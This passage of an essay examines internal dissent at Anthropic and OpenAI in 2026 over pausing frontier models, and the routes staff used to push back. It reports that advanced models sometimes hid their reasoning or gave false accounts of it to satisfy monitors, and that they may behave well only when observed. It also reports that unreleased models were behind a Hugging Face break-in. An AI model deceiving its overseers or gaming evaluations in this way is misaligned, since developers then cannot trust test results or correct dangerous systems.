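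That support looked doubtful in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. These are serious obstacles to a joint pause, but weaker reasons for a company to refuse to delay its own next model until it has better safeguards. A company can delay its own model without anyone's agreement, though it may lose ground.

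Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and it was about to go public. A slowdown can benefit the leading company, which is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, even if slowing down is a good idea.

In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He defended Anthropic's position as a leading developer as a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a leading company's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a leading company also spurs others to build superintelligence faster, and he considers even Anthropic's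 standards woefully inadequate. They might agree on which practices rivals have copied from Anthropic and still disagree about whether the copying justifies faster development.

Amodei promised to stop but did not tie the promise to a test. Hubinger already thought that Anthropic lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Anthropic did not treat that as a reason to stop. Whether Anthropic stops depends on what its leaders believe, and staff who distrust them have no test result to cite.

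### When a test no longer settles the argument

By late November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

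"Has this model passed the line?" is normally a tactical question, and researchers answer it by testing the model. People who worked on these models told Mills that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A good result then means much less. Suppose reviewers think that 20 out of every 100 models like this one would be dangerous, and that the test never fails a safe model:

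- If the test catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models, 82 models pass and two of them are dangerous. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous.
- If dangerous models can fool the test and it catches only two of them, 98 models pass and 18 are dangerous. A model that passes has about an 18% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as before the test.

In the second situation, two reviewers accept the same threshold and the same test result but still don't know whether the model is safe. Somebody has to decide how much risk to take, and the dispute becomes about whether to trust that person. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would choose profit over safety. A stricter threshold would not reassure these employees, because the same executives would apply it. The employees would want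 someone else to decide, or no new model, which makes the dispute strategic.

Toner's complaint about Altman was of the same kind, because a board that doubts its information can't rely on its own judgments. Robinson objected that the company could not count on correcting a wrong judgment afterwards. People usually accept losing a tactical argument when they expect a fair hearing next time and think the mistake can be repaired. Each of these people had lost confidence in one of those things.

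If doubters inside a company trust an outside evaluator such as METR, they could go back to arguing about evidence. But even when evaluators have full access, models may behave well only when observed, so outside evaluators can more easily increase trust in the people running the tests than improve the tests themselves.

Keeping strong models inside the company, an apparent compromise between releasing them and stopping, doesn't remove the danger. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use also carry risks, and unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and told Mills that Anthropic might slow down at its own expense. The company had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve its security. OpenAI pointed to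 its new safety requirements.

Mills's report shows that the debate was under way at both companies, but some of the people she quotes worked elsewhere, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or several hundred. In their replies, the companies did not dispute that staff were worried.

### Routes and results

People who disagreed with a company's direction tried several routes, and some got much further than others:

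| Route | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Argument with executives | Staff appeals for a pause, September 2026 | Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals |
| Internal channels | Group chats at Anthropic | Staff learned that colleagues shared their worries |
| The board | Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Altman returned in five days |
| Open letters | The threat to join Microsoft, 2023 | The board gave way |
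| Public criticism by current staff | Attacks on a political group that Brockman funded | Brockman cancelled a donation |
| Leaving | Amodei, Leike, LeCun, Coxon, Robinson | New companies, a move to a rival, or public attention |

The 2023 letter worked because nearly all the staff signed it and had job offers elsewhere. Later letters had less force. In early 2026, almost 100 OpenAI employees backed the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had defended in its talks with the Pentagon, Hvylya reports, citing The Atlantic. Their letter appeared hours after Altman announced his own Pentagon deal, too late to shape the announcement. More than 1,000 people across the industry backed the petition to pace the frontier, and its name soon appeared in Amodei's essay. This suggests the petition influenced him, though he gave other reasons for changing his mind.

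Staff who stayed and criticised in public have one of the better claims to a concrete result. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had openly attacked. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Researchers have this influence because their skills are scarce, and a junior employee with the same opinion would have much less. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

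OpenAI disputes part of this account. A spokesperson told Curi that its policy positions follow from what the company sees in its own technology, and executives were also responding to political pressure and safety incidents. Several causes acted in the same direction at once, so people outside the company cannot tell how much the researchers contributed.

Resignations drew the most attention, but their effect on the companies' plans is harder to find. Neither company stopped training because Coxon or Robinson resigned. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Outsiders may eventually change what the companies do.

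Public cases show that a route for raising disagreement exists and how using it can end, but not how often people use it or how often it works. If a company had 100 disagreements about its direction in a year and settled 95 in private, outsiders would see only the other five and might conclude that such disputes usually end in resignation. Amodei's objection to selling AGI to governments became public about nine years later, and only because a newspaper was investigating a much larger quarrel.

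Brockman told Stratechery that constant rethinking and a wide range of opinions are among OpenAI's strengths, and that he tries to make sure nobody feels alone with the weight of the work. The spokesperson who answered Curi also called the company's internal debate a good thing. There is some truth to this, because public disagreement makes a company easier for outsiders to check, even though it also makes the company harder to run.

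On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that the company limits how much dissent it will tolerate. OpenAI's explanation is also plausible, since leaked details of a powerful model could help attackers. Other employees with doubts had to decide which account to believe before they spoke to a reporter.
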